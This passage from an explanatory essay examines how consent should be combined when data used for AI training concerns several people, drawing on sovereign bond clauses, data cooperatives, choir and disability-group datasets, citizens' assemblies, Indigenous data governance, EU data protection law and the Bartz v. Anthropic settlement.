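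The method becomes more efficient as the group grows, because individual differences average out and the developer can predict the total. But Kominers and Weyl point out that the buyer then takes nearly all the gain. In the earlier example, a club of 300 would receive little more than $50 per member, roughly what the training costs them on average. Like the Clarke tax, the method is vulnerable to collusion among friends and requires the money to leave the group. The proposed refund returns nothing when all shares are equal.

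Kominers and Weyl expect people who care most about individual property rights to prefer a vote with a high quota, which is easier to explain and involves no taxes. A high-quota vote seems the better choice for private messages, at least until someone finds a way to set fair shares.

### Bonds with and without majority clauses

Government debt offers the best evidence on what happens when a market replaces unanimity with a quota. When a government cannot repay its bonds, it usually offers to exchange them for new ones worth less. Each investor wants the others to accept the loss so that the government can afford to pay the remaining bonds in full.

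Standard bonds under New York law once required every holder's consent to change the key terms. Gelpern and Gulati (2006), in *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, describe how almost nobody noticed when Kazakhstan issued bonds in 1997 with collective action clauses, which let 75 per cent of the holders change those terms. When Mexico did the same in 2003, it drew both praise and criticism from the financial world, and other countries followed.

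*Restructuring Sovereign Bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2021) covers 418 bonds from 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. In most of the restructurings, investors holding more than 90 per cent of the debt accepted. Refusals were more common where investors faced larger losses. Bonds with a majority clause had about as many refusals at first as bonds without one, but after the votes their holdout rate was 10 to 20 percentage points lower. So the clauses let the majority impose the deal on those who refused, as happened in Belize in 2006 to the holders of 12.5 per cent of one bond, but did not make investors more willing to accept.

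A quota protects a deal only if nobody can cheaply buy enough votes to block it. Schwarcz warns in *Sovereign Debt Restructuring* that investment funds can do this when the quota is as high as three quarters. Greece had this problem in 2012. Of its 42 bonds under foreign law, 35 had clauses that required two thirds or three quarters of each bond's holders to agree, and 18 of those missed the quota. Greece later paid the holdouts €6.4 billion in full. For bonds under Greek law, parliament introduced a single two-thirds vote across all of them, which bound every holder.

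Fang and colleagues then simulated what other clauses would have done, assuming that investors would have made the same choices. The figures show the share of debt included in the exchange:

| Restructuring | No clause | 75% of each bond | 50% of each bond and two thirds overall | Two thirds overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay 2003 | 91% | 94% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Argentina 2005 | 80% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
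| Greece 2012, foreign law | 61% | 71% | 73% | 100% |

The last figure for Greece is calculated as if holders of its foreign-law and domestic bonds had voted together. If the foreign-law holders had voted alone, their 61 per cent would have fallen short of two thirds.

Bonds are a limited guide to shared data for two reasons. First, they are separable in the sense used for group chats. A government can exchange one investor's bonds without touching another's, so a holdout doesn't stop the deal even without a clause. The high acceptance rates therefore show how well asking people individually can work, not how often groups reach unanimity. Second, bondholders mostly want money, and those who lose the vote receive the same new bond as everyone else.

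The bonds are a better guide to who should vote together. No holder accepted in nine of Greece's foreign-law bonds, but a single vote across all the debt would have overruled them. A messaging company that held one vote across all its users could likewise hand over the five friends' chat even if all five had said no. Pooling votes makes sense for bondholders because they have similar claims on the same government, but members of other chats have no claim to Dan's messages.

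### How much a developer needs one record

Members of a group chat usually have very little leverage, unlike landowners whose land a road cannot avoid. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat of 1,000 short messages has perhaps 20,000 tokens, or about one part in 800 million. In 2025 Vanity Fair reported testimony from Meta's expert in a copyright case that a single book had changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 per cent. Meta had an interest in a low figure, but one chat would normally have an even smaller effect than a book.

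If Dan holds out for more money, the developer can use another chat. Dan therefore has little reason to bargain, and the rest of the group loses only a small payment. This weakens much of the economic case against letting one person veto the use of an ordinary chat. Suppose a developer needs a million chats and asks ten million groups of twenty people, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. About 12 per cent of the groups would agree unanimously, which would yield about 1.2 million chats, but groups whose members think alike would be overrepresented.

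Having alternatives does not always help, as Kominers and Weyl show for buyers of land and radio frequencies. It depends on what the buyer can substitute:

- **Any group within each category.** Suppose a developer needs one chat on each of 100 subjects, and each group it asks agrees with a probability of 12 per cent. With 100 groups to ask on each subject, it almost always succeeds. With ten, it almost never does.
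- **Any complete group.** Suppose it needs every member of one online community of 100 people, and there are 100 such communities. If each person agrees with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that even one community agrees unanimously is about 0.3 per cent.

Data on rare diseases is much harder to replace, but this alone does not give one patient much leverage. Suppose 200 people are known to have a disease and a developer needs 150 of their genomes. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the developer will almost certainly get enough, and one refusal makes no difference. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the developer's chance of getting enough falls to about 7 per cent. A patient could still hold out successfully if theirs were the only family with a particular mutation. Patients who acted together would have far more power, which is one reason to form a data cooperative.

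Recordings of a language with few speakers can be irreplaceable and still give their owners little bargaining power. Suppose the best recording of a language with 2,000 speakers is of a village meeting forty years ago, at which thirty people spoke. A speech recogniser for that language would earn a developer very little, so the developer could refuse a demand for more money. If the deal failed, the people who lost most might be the speakers who wanted the recogniser. But the deal is more likely to fail because people on the recording can't be reached than because one of them holds out for more money. Some of the thirty will have died, and perhaps nobody can identify the rest.

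## Data cooperatives and other bodies that decide for a group

The thirty people on the village recording cannot all answer a developer, but the language's 2,000 speakers could choose a few people to answer for them. Unlike five friends with one chat, such a body has time to read a contract and may hold enough data to ask for better terms. It will also make decisions that some of the people it represents would have made differently.

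Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, explain that members of a data cooperative typically have one vote each on how it uses their pooled data. In a data trust, appointed trustees manage the data under a legal deed, while a data union mainly negotiates with outside companies. They also define a cooperative as one whose members each keep ownership of their own data. Collective voting and individual ownership can conflict, because the majority may outvote a member who wants their data left out. A cooperative has to specify in its statutes which takes priority.

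### How MIDATA divides its decisions

A non-profit cooperative in Zürich runs a platform where people store personal data, especially health data, and share it with researchers if they wish. The statutes that MIDATA (2019) adopted divide the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the statutes, merging or dissolving | General assembly of members | Two thirds of votes cast |
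| Electing the board and the ethics council, approving the accounts | General assembly of members | More than half of votes cast |
| Terms for earning income from outside use of the data | Board | More than half of board members present |
| Advice on whether a project is ethical | Data ethics council | Unanimity if possible, otherwise a majority |
| Sharing one person's data | That person | Explicit consent |

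Each member decides alone whether to release their data, even when it is anonymised, and can delete it from the platform at any time. Members therefore never vote on releasing anybody's data. Before anyone is asked, the cooperative's ethics council reviews each project and advises the board, giving the minority's view as well as the majority's when the council is divided. If the board ignores the advice, the council can call a special meeting of the members.

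MIDATA also doesn't let people sell access to their data, and any income goes to the cooperative's own purposes. People therefore can't gain by holding out for a higher price, and those short of money have no financial reason to share their medical histories. If the cooperative dissolves, it must invite people to export their data and then delete it, a guarantee that 23andMe's customers lacked when that company went bankrupt.

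The votes may represent few people. Anyone can open an account, but only members can vote, and they must pay 40 Swiss francs and normally live in Switzerland. The statutes set no minimum attendance, so if 10,000 people had accounts, 1,000 of them were members and 50 came to the assembly, 26 people could elect the board. Two thirds of the votes cast could amend the article that gives each person control of their own data. New members accept the statutes when they apply.

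One tenth of MIDATA's members can force a special meeting, and any member can leave at the end of a year with three months' notice. The right to delete one's data protects a member who objects to a decision more than either of these, because it applies whatever the result of the vote. MIDATA's *Become a member* shows that the cooperative was still recruiting in 2026.

Other organisations use the same name for something quite different. The Danish association data.coop provides its members with digital services designed to protect their privacy. Its general assembly also elects a five-person board, but the members are mainly choosing who runs their services, not who may use their data. In *Data cooperative*, Fink (2024) finds that many data cooperatives elect a board to spare members work, while others are trying direct voting through software. Fink also repeats a warning from research on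 older cooperatives that many became ordinary hierarchies because they did not teach their members how to run them.

### Whether a member's yes binds people who never joined

Suppose Ana joins a cooperative like MIDATA in Zürich and uploads the friends' chat. MIDATA's statutes have no clause about other people described in a member's data. If the cooperative treated the chat as Ana's data, her consent would release Dan's messages too. Likewise, a woman who shared her genome would be deciding for her sister.

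The board and the ethics council might spot the problem and turn the project down. But they could not supply Dan's permission, because a cooperative gets its authority from its members, and Ana has no authority over Dan's words to give it. Dan never accepted the statutes, so nobody can argue that he agreed beforehand to be bound by a vote, even one of 900 to 100.

A cooperative could refuse any record unless everyone involved in it had joined or agreed. This would exclude most chats. If a random tenth of people belonged, the chance that the other four people in a member's group chat also belonged would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Friends often join things together, so the real figure would be higher. The requirement works much better for groups that join as a whole, such as a choir or a patients' association.

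European law considers disagreements between members, but not people like Dan. Under the European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022), a data cooperative's members are the people the data describes, or small businesses. Its main aims are to help members exercise their rights over data, let them discuss how others should use it, and negotiate terms before they consent. Recital 31, in the act's explanatory introduction, mentions finding solutions when members of a group disagree about data that relates to several of them. It also states that rights under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, are personal and cannot be waived. If Ana and Dan both belonged, a cooperative could mediate between them and bargain for both, but it could not use a vote to take away Dan's right to refuse consent or withdraw it later.

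The Act is still in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal it and move parts of it into another law, the Data Act, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The rule that these rights are personal comes from the GDPR, so it should survive even if the definition of a data cooperative is dropped.

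### Fifteen choirs and an intermediary

A choir can join as a whole, and its recordings are hard to split into individual voices. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 British community choirs that recorded songs by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The artists worked with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers at Stability AI to train singing models for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. The project appointed an independent data steward, who held online meetings with the singers and then surveyed them, receiving more than 100 responses.

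| Survey question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Not comfortable with the two artists training a model | 4% |
| Not comfortable with later users training a model | Over 25% |
| Interested in credit for the choir | Over 92% |
| Interested in credit for themselves | 34% |

The sixfold difference between the first two figures is good evidence that asking for a single yes or no to "AI training" is too crude. The singers had met the artists and knew about the exhibition, while the later users could have been anybody. The 4 per cent figure needs some caution, since singers who disliked the whole idea had probably not taken part. The answers about credit suggest that most singers thought of the recording as the choir's, so a group decision is more natural here than it would be for the five friends.

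The project then used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and software groups those who vote alike. Only 37 people voted, casting more than 700 votes. The software sorted them into three groups, one fairly relaxed about reuse and two opposed to public sharing and commercial use. About 80 per cent were interested in non-commercial sharing that credited the choirs and kept the same terms, and 90 per cent agreed to share the recordings with users who complied with the licence. Ding and colleagues concluded that a non-commercial Creative Commons licence would suit the choirs.

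The votes of 37 people are weak support for that conclusion. If the choirs had 300 singers between them, about one in eight voted. The 90 per cent agreement also shows little, because people can accept users who obey the terms while disagreeing about what the terms should be. A Creative Commons licence is a poor fit for the two groups that opposed public sharing, because it lets anyone who obtains the recordings pass them on. A licence that the intermediary grants to one user at a time would suit them better.

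The project's legal arrangements allow for this. They have three parts:

- A company, Serpentine LLC, acts as the "trusted data intermediary". It signs contracts, licenses the recordings to others and enforces the terms.
- In a performance rights agreement, singers use the rights that performers have in their own performances to set conditions on use, security, credit and payment.
- A data rights mandate lets solo singers, whose voices can identify them, authorise the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights.

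The intermediary thus gets its power from the people who signed, not from the poll. This is a sounder basis than a vote, because a singer who does not sign hands over no rights. The weak point is that the intermediary has an interest in having the recordings used. Serpentine's exhibition depended on them, and the team that ran the intermediary included Serpentine curators. A singer who thought a later licence was a mistake would have to complain to the intermediary itself. Ruhaak's preference for making it easy to replace the people who decide is especially relevant here.

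A singer who changes their mind before training can withdraw only part of what they gave. The engineers placed eight microphones close to the soloists, four around the room and one that captured sound from all directions. They could remove a soloist's own track, but the soloist's voice would remain in the room recordings.

### When a board speaks for its members

Many groups already have a body that could decide for them, so they may not need to create one. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, worked with three disability organisations that had each collected 400 photographs to improve how AI image generators portray their members. Two could say clearly where decisions came from. An organisation of blind and partially sighted people in Kenya kept a written handbook, and a large American organisation of people with dwarfism sent important questions to an elected board, which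 decided by majority. But in each organisation, one project lead made the final decisions about its dataset.

All three project leads chose a Creative Commons licence that requires users to give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms, then added their own restrictions. The dwarfism organisation banned any use by the entertainment or pharmaceutical industries, including medical research, because its members had long suffered from mocking performances and marketing that treated dwarfism as something to correct.

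The pharmaceutical ban shows how a body can speak for a group and still misrepresent some of its members. In 2021, American regulators approved a drug that makes children with the most common form of dwarfism grow faster, and some families choose it. If a parent in the organisation wanted more research of this kind, the ban would still keep the group's photographs out of it. The harm is small, since the parent can offer their own family's pictures to researchers. It would be much greater if the organisation controlled the only medical data on a rare condition.

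Open disagreement can also be risky for members. When the leaders of the dwarfism organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly and others filed complaints. The organisation put some people on probation, and a few were only returning five years later. Choksi and colleagues say this made the leaders wary of raising any sensitive subject, including the use of members' data for AI. In a second organisation, leaders often asked for consent to share members' details in large WhatsApp groups. Members seemed comfortable with this, but anyone who wants to refuse has to do so in front of everyone, much like the lone objectors in the bidding game with photographs.

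### Panels chosen by lot

A random sample avoids some of these problems, because nobody on it has an office to protect. The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues propose would follow the practice of citizens' assemblies:

1. The organisers invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people chosen at random.
2. From those who volunteer, a second lottery picks 30 to 200 members who match the population in age, gender, income and so on, and perhaps in their attitudes to privacy.
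3. Companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners explain the request and answer questions.
4. The members discuss it in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator.
5. They accept the request, reject it or accept it with conditions. Only recommendations that at least 75 per cent support go forward.

The assembly would decide on each purpose, such as training image generators, rather than on each company. A national data protection authority might run it, and a new panel would meet when the technology or the law changed.

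To show how this might work for generative AI, Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that offers several platforms money for their users' pictures. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's photographs. It refuses because the users could not have foreseen this use when they uploaded the pictures. No assembly has met to consider such a request, so the imagined refusal shows what the proposal's designers think a well-informed panel might say and is not evidence of what a real one would do.

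Real citizens' assemblies are more informative about the quota. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90 per cent of members. Members write and revise the proposals as they talk, so unpopular ideas tend to disappear before the final vote, which helps explain the high agreement. Members have less room to do this when a company asks for a yes or no, unless the company will accept conditions.

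The 75 per cent rule applies to refusals as well as to permission. If 60 per cent of a panel wants to refuse, the panel makes no recommendation and the default decides the outcome. For training on old photographs, the default should be refusal. Otherwise a company could go ahead after persuading only about a quarter of the panel.

Chance can also change a panel's decision. Suppose 70 per cent of the population would approve a request after hearing the evidence, so it should narrowly fail a 75 per cent threshold. A random panel of 100 would still reach the threshold about 16 per cent of the time, and a panel of 15 about 30 per cent. If a company could put the request to five separate panels of 100, at least one would approve it about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.837⁵). Using a new panel for each request protects members from pressure, but it also gives a company that resubmits a request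 another chance of approval.

Kyi and colleagues accept that their proposal reduces individual control. They suggest letting people opt out and holding separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, such as the one for women and racialised people in their imagined case. Opting out doesn't help someone who does not know that a friend posted a picture of them. Separate assemblies bring back the problem of conflicting decisions, because the same photograph can fall under two of them. If the general assembly allowed training and the women's assembly refused, another rule would have to determine whether a picture of a married couple could be used.

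Kyi and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which assemblies only recommend default settings that each person can change. This version is easier to reconcile with the GDPR. It also gives the panel a task that suits it, because a hundred well-informed strangers can judge whether platforms should treat silence as refusal, but not whether Dan's friends may share what he wrote about losing his job.

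### Decisions by a people

Some groups have a stronger claim to decide together than any sample of people or association does, because they governed themselves long before anyone wanted their data. The best-known dispute concerns the Havasupai, a people of about 650 who live in the Grand Canyon. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, who hoped the work would explain their high rate of diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration.

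The New York Times reported in 2010 that the university had agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the remaining blood. The geneticist who led the work maintained that she had permission for wider studies. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the consent forms were good enough.

Better consent forms would have dealt with only part of the Havasupai's complaint. The migration research suggested that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's account of originating in the canyon. That finding also affected members who had never given blood, and a donor's consent to a study of their own DNA could not authorize a study of the whole tribe's origins.

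This is a problem for the rule that only identifiable people count as parties. The rule keeps the list of voters from running to millions, but a people with its own government doesn't lengthen the list that way, because one body can decide for it. So when the research is about the tribe, it seems reasonable to treat the tribe itself as a party, alongside the people whose blood is used.

An international network of Indigenous researchers and advocates published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 for Indigenous peoples generally. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as asserting collective rather than merely individual control over data. They do not prescribe a consent rule, and a single rule could hardly suit peoples whose ways of deciding differ so much.

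In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and used the recordings to build a speech recogniser. Wired later reported that some 2,500 people had recorded about 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence allows uses that benefit Māori. This is a good example of people consenting to let a body make later decisions about their data, because those who took part knew who would hold the recordings and for what purpose.

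Te Hiku has less authority over the Māori language as a whole, because it answers to the tribes of its own region, while people speak Māori all over New Zealand and beyond. A guardian also cannot refuse the use of recordings that others have put online. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its speech recogniser Whisper lists nearly 1,400 hours of Māori audio in the training data, and Te Hiku's staff protested that nobody had asked Māori for it.

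A people should at least be able to remove whoever speaks for them. The Havasupai elect their tribal council, which gives it a better claim to represent them than an elder chosen by a researcher or an advocacy group that nobody voted for. Even an elected council may poorly represent members who live elsewhere, or who are sick and want research that the majority distrusts.

A tribal council can keep researchers off its land, but it has little power to stop a member who disagrees with its refusal from mailing a DNA kit to a company, and perhaps it should not stop them. One compromise would let members share their own genomes but forbid the company to draw conclusions about the tribe as a whole. A researcher can follow that condition in a single study, but a developer that trains a general model on the genome cannot easily promise to, because anyone might later ask the model about the tribe.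 If instead the council agrees and a member does not, the member's blood is not used, because the tribe's permission is needed in addition to the donor's.

### Bargaining as a group

The Mozilla Foundation launched the Mozilla Data Collective in 2025 as a platform where communities and organisations publish datasets and choose who may use them and under which licence. This gives a small language group more control than posting its recordings on an open website. But the uploader makes these choices, so whether a contributor who disagrees has any say depends on how the uploading community or organisation makes decisions.

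A licence is also only as useful as its enforcement. The project lead at the Kenyan organisation asked Choksi and colleagues whether anybody would check for violations or the terms were "just suggestions". The researchers concede that licences alone cannot prevent misuse. An organisation with a handful of staff is unlikely to discover that a developer has trained on its 400 photographs, let alone sue.

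Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and communities pool their data and let trusted intermediaries negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and a person who sells alone gets very little. An intermediary representing ten million chats could put pressure on an AI company by refusing access, which the members of a single chat cannot do.

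Its threat to withhold the data is credible only if outsiders cannot supply the same records. Suppose 60 per cent of people join a coalition that is refusing a developer's terms, while everyone else would say yes. If members and non-members mix at random, the developer's access to five-person chats depends on the consent rule:

| Consent rule | Yes votes needed | Chats the developer can still use |
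|---|---|---|
| Single-consent | 1 of 5 | 92% |
| Majority | 3 of 5 | 32% |
| Supermajority (three quarters) | 4 of 5 | 9% |
| Unanimity | 5 of 5 | 1% |

Under the single-consent rule, even a coalition that most people have joined can hardly keep anything back, because nearly every chat includes a non-member who can consent to sharing it. Under unanimity, the same coalition is very strong, because any member can refuse. Friends tend to join together, which would narrow the gap, but the coalition would still be stronger under unanimity. Anyone who wants collective bargaining over shared data therefore has a reason to oppose the single-consent rule, apart from Dan's right to his own words.

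Competition law may be a more immediate obstacle, since an agreement among many sellers to refuse a buyer's terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to state that such coalitions do not break antitrust law, but admit in a footnote that a very powerful one could harm the market. It could also harm some of its own members, because an intermediary that negotiates for millions will seek terms that suit most of them, and may give up the condition that matters most to a few in return for a large payment.

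The safest way to combine collective bargaining with individual consent is to let the body refuse and negotiate for everyone but leave final approval to each party. The cooperative in Zürich already works roughly like this for data that concerns one person. This weakens the body's bargaining position, because it cannot promise a developer all its members' data. If 90 per cent of members accept the negotiated terms, the developer gets 90 per cent of the records that concern one person but a much smaller share of the group chats, because each participant can veto a chat's use. The developer will therefore pay less, and the members who accepted will bear part of that loss.

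## What law and practice require of those who train on shared data

A cooperative can leave final approval to each party only if a developer asks it for the data. Developers collect much of their training data from the open web without asking any such body. Website operators set most of the permissions there, and the people the data is about rarely have a say.

### From upload to training set

Suppose Ana posts the party photograph on her blog, and Dan is visibly drunk in it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) traces how such pictures get into CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images.

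| Step | Who acts | Whose answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| The picture goes online | Ana | Ana's |
| A crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves the blog to the public archive Common Crawl | Common Crawl | The site administrator's |
| The picture's address and caption go into the collection | The collection's makers | Nobody's |
| The picture is downloaded from that address | The developer | That of the company storing the picture, if the developer's software checks |
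| Training | The developer | Nobody's |

Dan has no say at any step. Site administrators use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they admit and the pages those crawlers may open, but compliance is largely voluntary.

Lee and colleagues studied two subsets of the collection, keeping only images with English captions. They searched the captions, images and file metadata for copyright notices. About 2.5 per cent of the images studied had one, which suggests about 122 million in the full collection. Two people also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45 per cent of the total. About 60 per cent of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms forbid automated copying.

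The robots.txt files gave little protection either. When a site's file named OpenAI's crawler, it blocked that crawler completely for 93 per cent of the images, but rules addressed to all crawlers imposed a complete block for only 4 per cent. The standard software for downloading the collection does not identify itself as an AI crawler, so a developer can use it to collect images from sites that have refused well-known AI crawlers.

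Lee and colleagues conclude that the people who maintain websites often do not own the data on them. About 46 per cent of the images from the top 50 domains came from companies that store or deliver content for other people's sites. The collection records each picture's address but not the page it appeared on, so nobody can check the terms of Ana's blog. The evidence on ownership is good but indirect, because the researchers classified the companies and did not trace who owned particular images. They found tracing so difficult that they counted whoever put an image on a page as its owner. They also assumed that this person had any permission needed, which for the party photograph amounts to the single-consent rule.

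### How websites began to refuse

Text collections have the same problem. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined archived copies, from 2016 to April 2024, of 14,000 web domains behind three widely used collections. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text came from sites that completely shut out at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 per cent, and among the largest sources it had risen from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase.

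These figures show what administrators wanted, and a forum's administrator decides for everyone who posts there. Whether the administrator refuses or licenses the data, the decision also covers members who disagree with it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Reddit had licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year, a deal on which the users had no vote.

Website owners have gained stronger tools since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Standards bodies have been working on signals that could allow search engines but refuse training, a distinction robots.txt does not express well. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the new signals should treat a site's silence as consent or refusal, and favours opt-in.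 Under either default, the site would still decide for Dan.

### Training without consent in Europe

European data protection law gives Dan a claim of his own, because the photograph is his personal data as well as Ana's, just as the marked exam script was information about both the trainee and the examiner. A developer that relied on consent would need both Dan's and Ana's, which in practice would be a unanimity rule with an opt-in default.

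Developers usually rely instead on legitimate interests, another of the law's six grounds, which does not require anyone's consent. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Those people can then object. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted that this ground can cover training if the company passes the test in the particular case.

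In its opinion, the Board considers what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data is online. This helps Dan, who may never have seen Ana's blog. The Board also suggested safeguards, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason, and waiting before training so that they have time to do so. It said that a trained model is not always anonymous, so an objection may still matter after training, though unlearning methods may not be able to satisfy it.

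In May 2025, Germany's Cologne Higher Regional Court applied the legitimate interest test and refused a consumer association's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which included removing details such as full names and phone numbers and letting users object or make their posts private.

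The ruling gives less protection to people who appear in other users' posts. European law generally forbids companies to process sensitive data, such as information about health, without a special justification. The court held that when a post contains such data about someone else, the ban takes effect only once that person asks for its removal. If Ben wrote publicly about Farid's illness, Farid would have to find the post before he could ask. Excluding children's accounts also doesn't exclude children who appear in their parents' pictures. The court decided the case in fast-track proceedings, and a full trial could examine these questions further.

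### What one objection does to someone else's post

Meta's objection form applies to individual accounts. The company has told users that even after they object, it may still use information about them if someone else mentions them or shares a picture they appear in. Dan's objection therefore covers what he posts himself, but not Ana's public picture of him.

Suppose one user in twenty objects, objectors are spread evenly, and each public picture shows five users, including the one who uploaded it. Then 23 per cent of pictures show at least one objector (1 − 0.95⁵), but only 5 per cent were uploaded by one. Meta would still train on the other 18 per cent, nearly four in five of the pictures that show an objector.

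The law seems to give Dan more say than the form does. He can object to the use of his personal data wherever it appears, including in Ana's picture. If his objection succeeds and he can't be separated from the picture, the company has to remove the whole picture, so his objection works as a veto. But he has to give reasons relating to his own situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling grounds that override them. Embarrassment is a good reason, and no single picture is likely to be essential to a model.

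Dan also has to know that the picture exists. A developer could look for him by running face recognition on every image it holds, but that would intrude on everyone else in the collection. It would be better for Dan to point out one copy and the developer to find the others by comparing files.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write the use of legitimate interests for AI into its data protection law. The European Commission proposed an article on this in November 2025, in a package that would also move the rules on data cooperatives. In a statement on the proposal, EAIF (2026) summarised the article's conditions as the usual balancing of interests, extra safeguards and a right to object that companies could not override.

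The member states first opposed the article, as Agence Europe reported in April 2026 in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but they adopted a version of it six months later. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test would remain, and that people could object under the existing rules whatever legal ground the company relied on. Developers could not deliberately collect sensitive data such as health records. If they found some in their training data, they would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

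The change to the right to object matters most for shared data. Under the Commission's version, Dan could refuse without giving a reason, while under the member states' version he would again need reasons, which the company's interests might outweigh.

Critics think the safeguards offer almost no protection. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, founder of the privacy campaign group, called the text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the safeguards repeat duties companies already have. This is largely right for training based on legitimate interests, since the right to object already applies there. The group also argues that companies' interests would normally prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. Whether they would depends on how strictly regulators and courts apply the balancing test.

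None of this is law yet. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October.

### Half a million books with several owners

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, is the largest test so far of how to combine several owners' answers in an AI case. Authors sued the developer Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but let the claims over the pirated copies proceed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books before costs. Most of these books had at least two owners, usually an author and a publisher.

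The rules for co-owners appear in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. Authors, publishers and heirs could all claim if they held the right to reproduce a book or received royalties from it. The settlement combined their answers in two ways:

- One owner's claim was enough to secure payment for a book. The claimant had to name any other owners they knew of, who could then receive their shares without filing a claim.
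- One owner's refusal took the book out for everybody. An author who wanted to sue separately could opt out, and the publisher and any co-authors then received nothing.

If every owner of a book stayed silent, they got no money and lost the right to sue over the past copying. Keeping a book in the settlement therefore required its owners' unanimous consent, and silence counted as consent.

This let any owner hold out. A co-author could have opted out and demanded money from the others to opt back in. The settlement let people change their minds but banned side payments for it, and the court could refer violations to prosecutors. Under the ban, owners can still refuse on principle but can't profit from refusing. A similar rule would suit a group chat, though friends could easily evade it.

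Few owners used the veto. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), 350 valid opt-outs covered 1,802 books, or 0.4 per cent, while owners claimed 91.3 per cent of the books. This suggests that a large scheme can survive one-person vetoes when it treats silence as consent. But the owners were choosing whether to take money for something that had already happened. People might refuse far more often if asked about future training on their private messages.

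The same order shows that silence may not mean consent. The court accepted late opt-outs from an aunt and nephew who had written a book together. The nephew had never received the notice, and the aunt lived in Mexico, spoke Spanish and had suffered a stroke. The court rejected a late request from an entertainment lawyer to whom the settlement's administrator had mailed three notices.

Owners also had to divide the money. For most books, the default was half to the authors and half to the publishers, with co-authors sharing their half equally. Anyone could claim a different split by producing a contract, and a court-appointed lawyer made the final decision if the owners could not agree. *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes these divisions as "largely collateral" to the case against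 Anthropic.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes publishers that claimed all the money for books where they were due half, or claimed a share of books whose rights had returned to the author. Several publishers said they had made mistakes on bulk forms. The administrator doubled the time for disputing a claim to 60 days, but in November authors were still finding that their corrections had not taken effect. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, money for books left out of the first round of payments would stay in reserve.

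Opting out did not end these disputes. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* describes an author who left the settlement, sued Anthropic separately and asked the court to stop the publisher, Wiley, from sharing the proceeds.

The settlement counted only people with an economic stake in a book. The Authors Guild explains that a translator paid only a fee would get nothing, because they have no continuing right to royalties. The people described in a memoir had no claim either, although some of them may have had more to lose from its use than the publisher did.

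### Policy options and their costs

The most demanding option is a duty to ask every identifiable party before training. The Bartz administrator sent notices to some 506,000 potential owners and expected to spend about $15 million, or about $30 per owner, including the cost of handling claims. It could use registers of books and publishers' records, but no register lists the people in a photograph. The duty would also exclude almost all shared data if most people ignored the requests. If one person in five said yes, only 0.03 per cent of five-person pictures could be used (0.2⁵).

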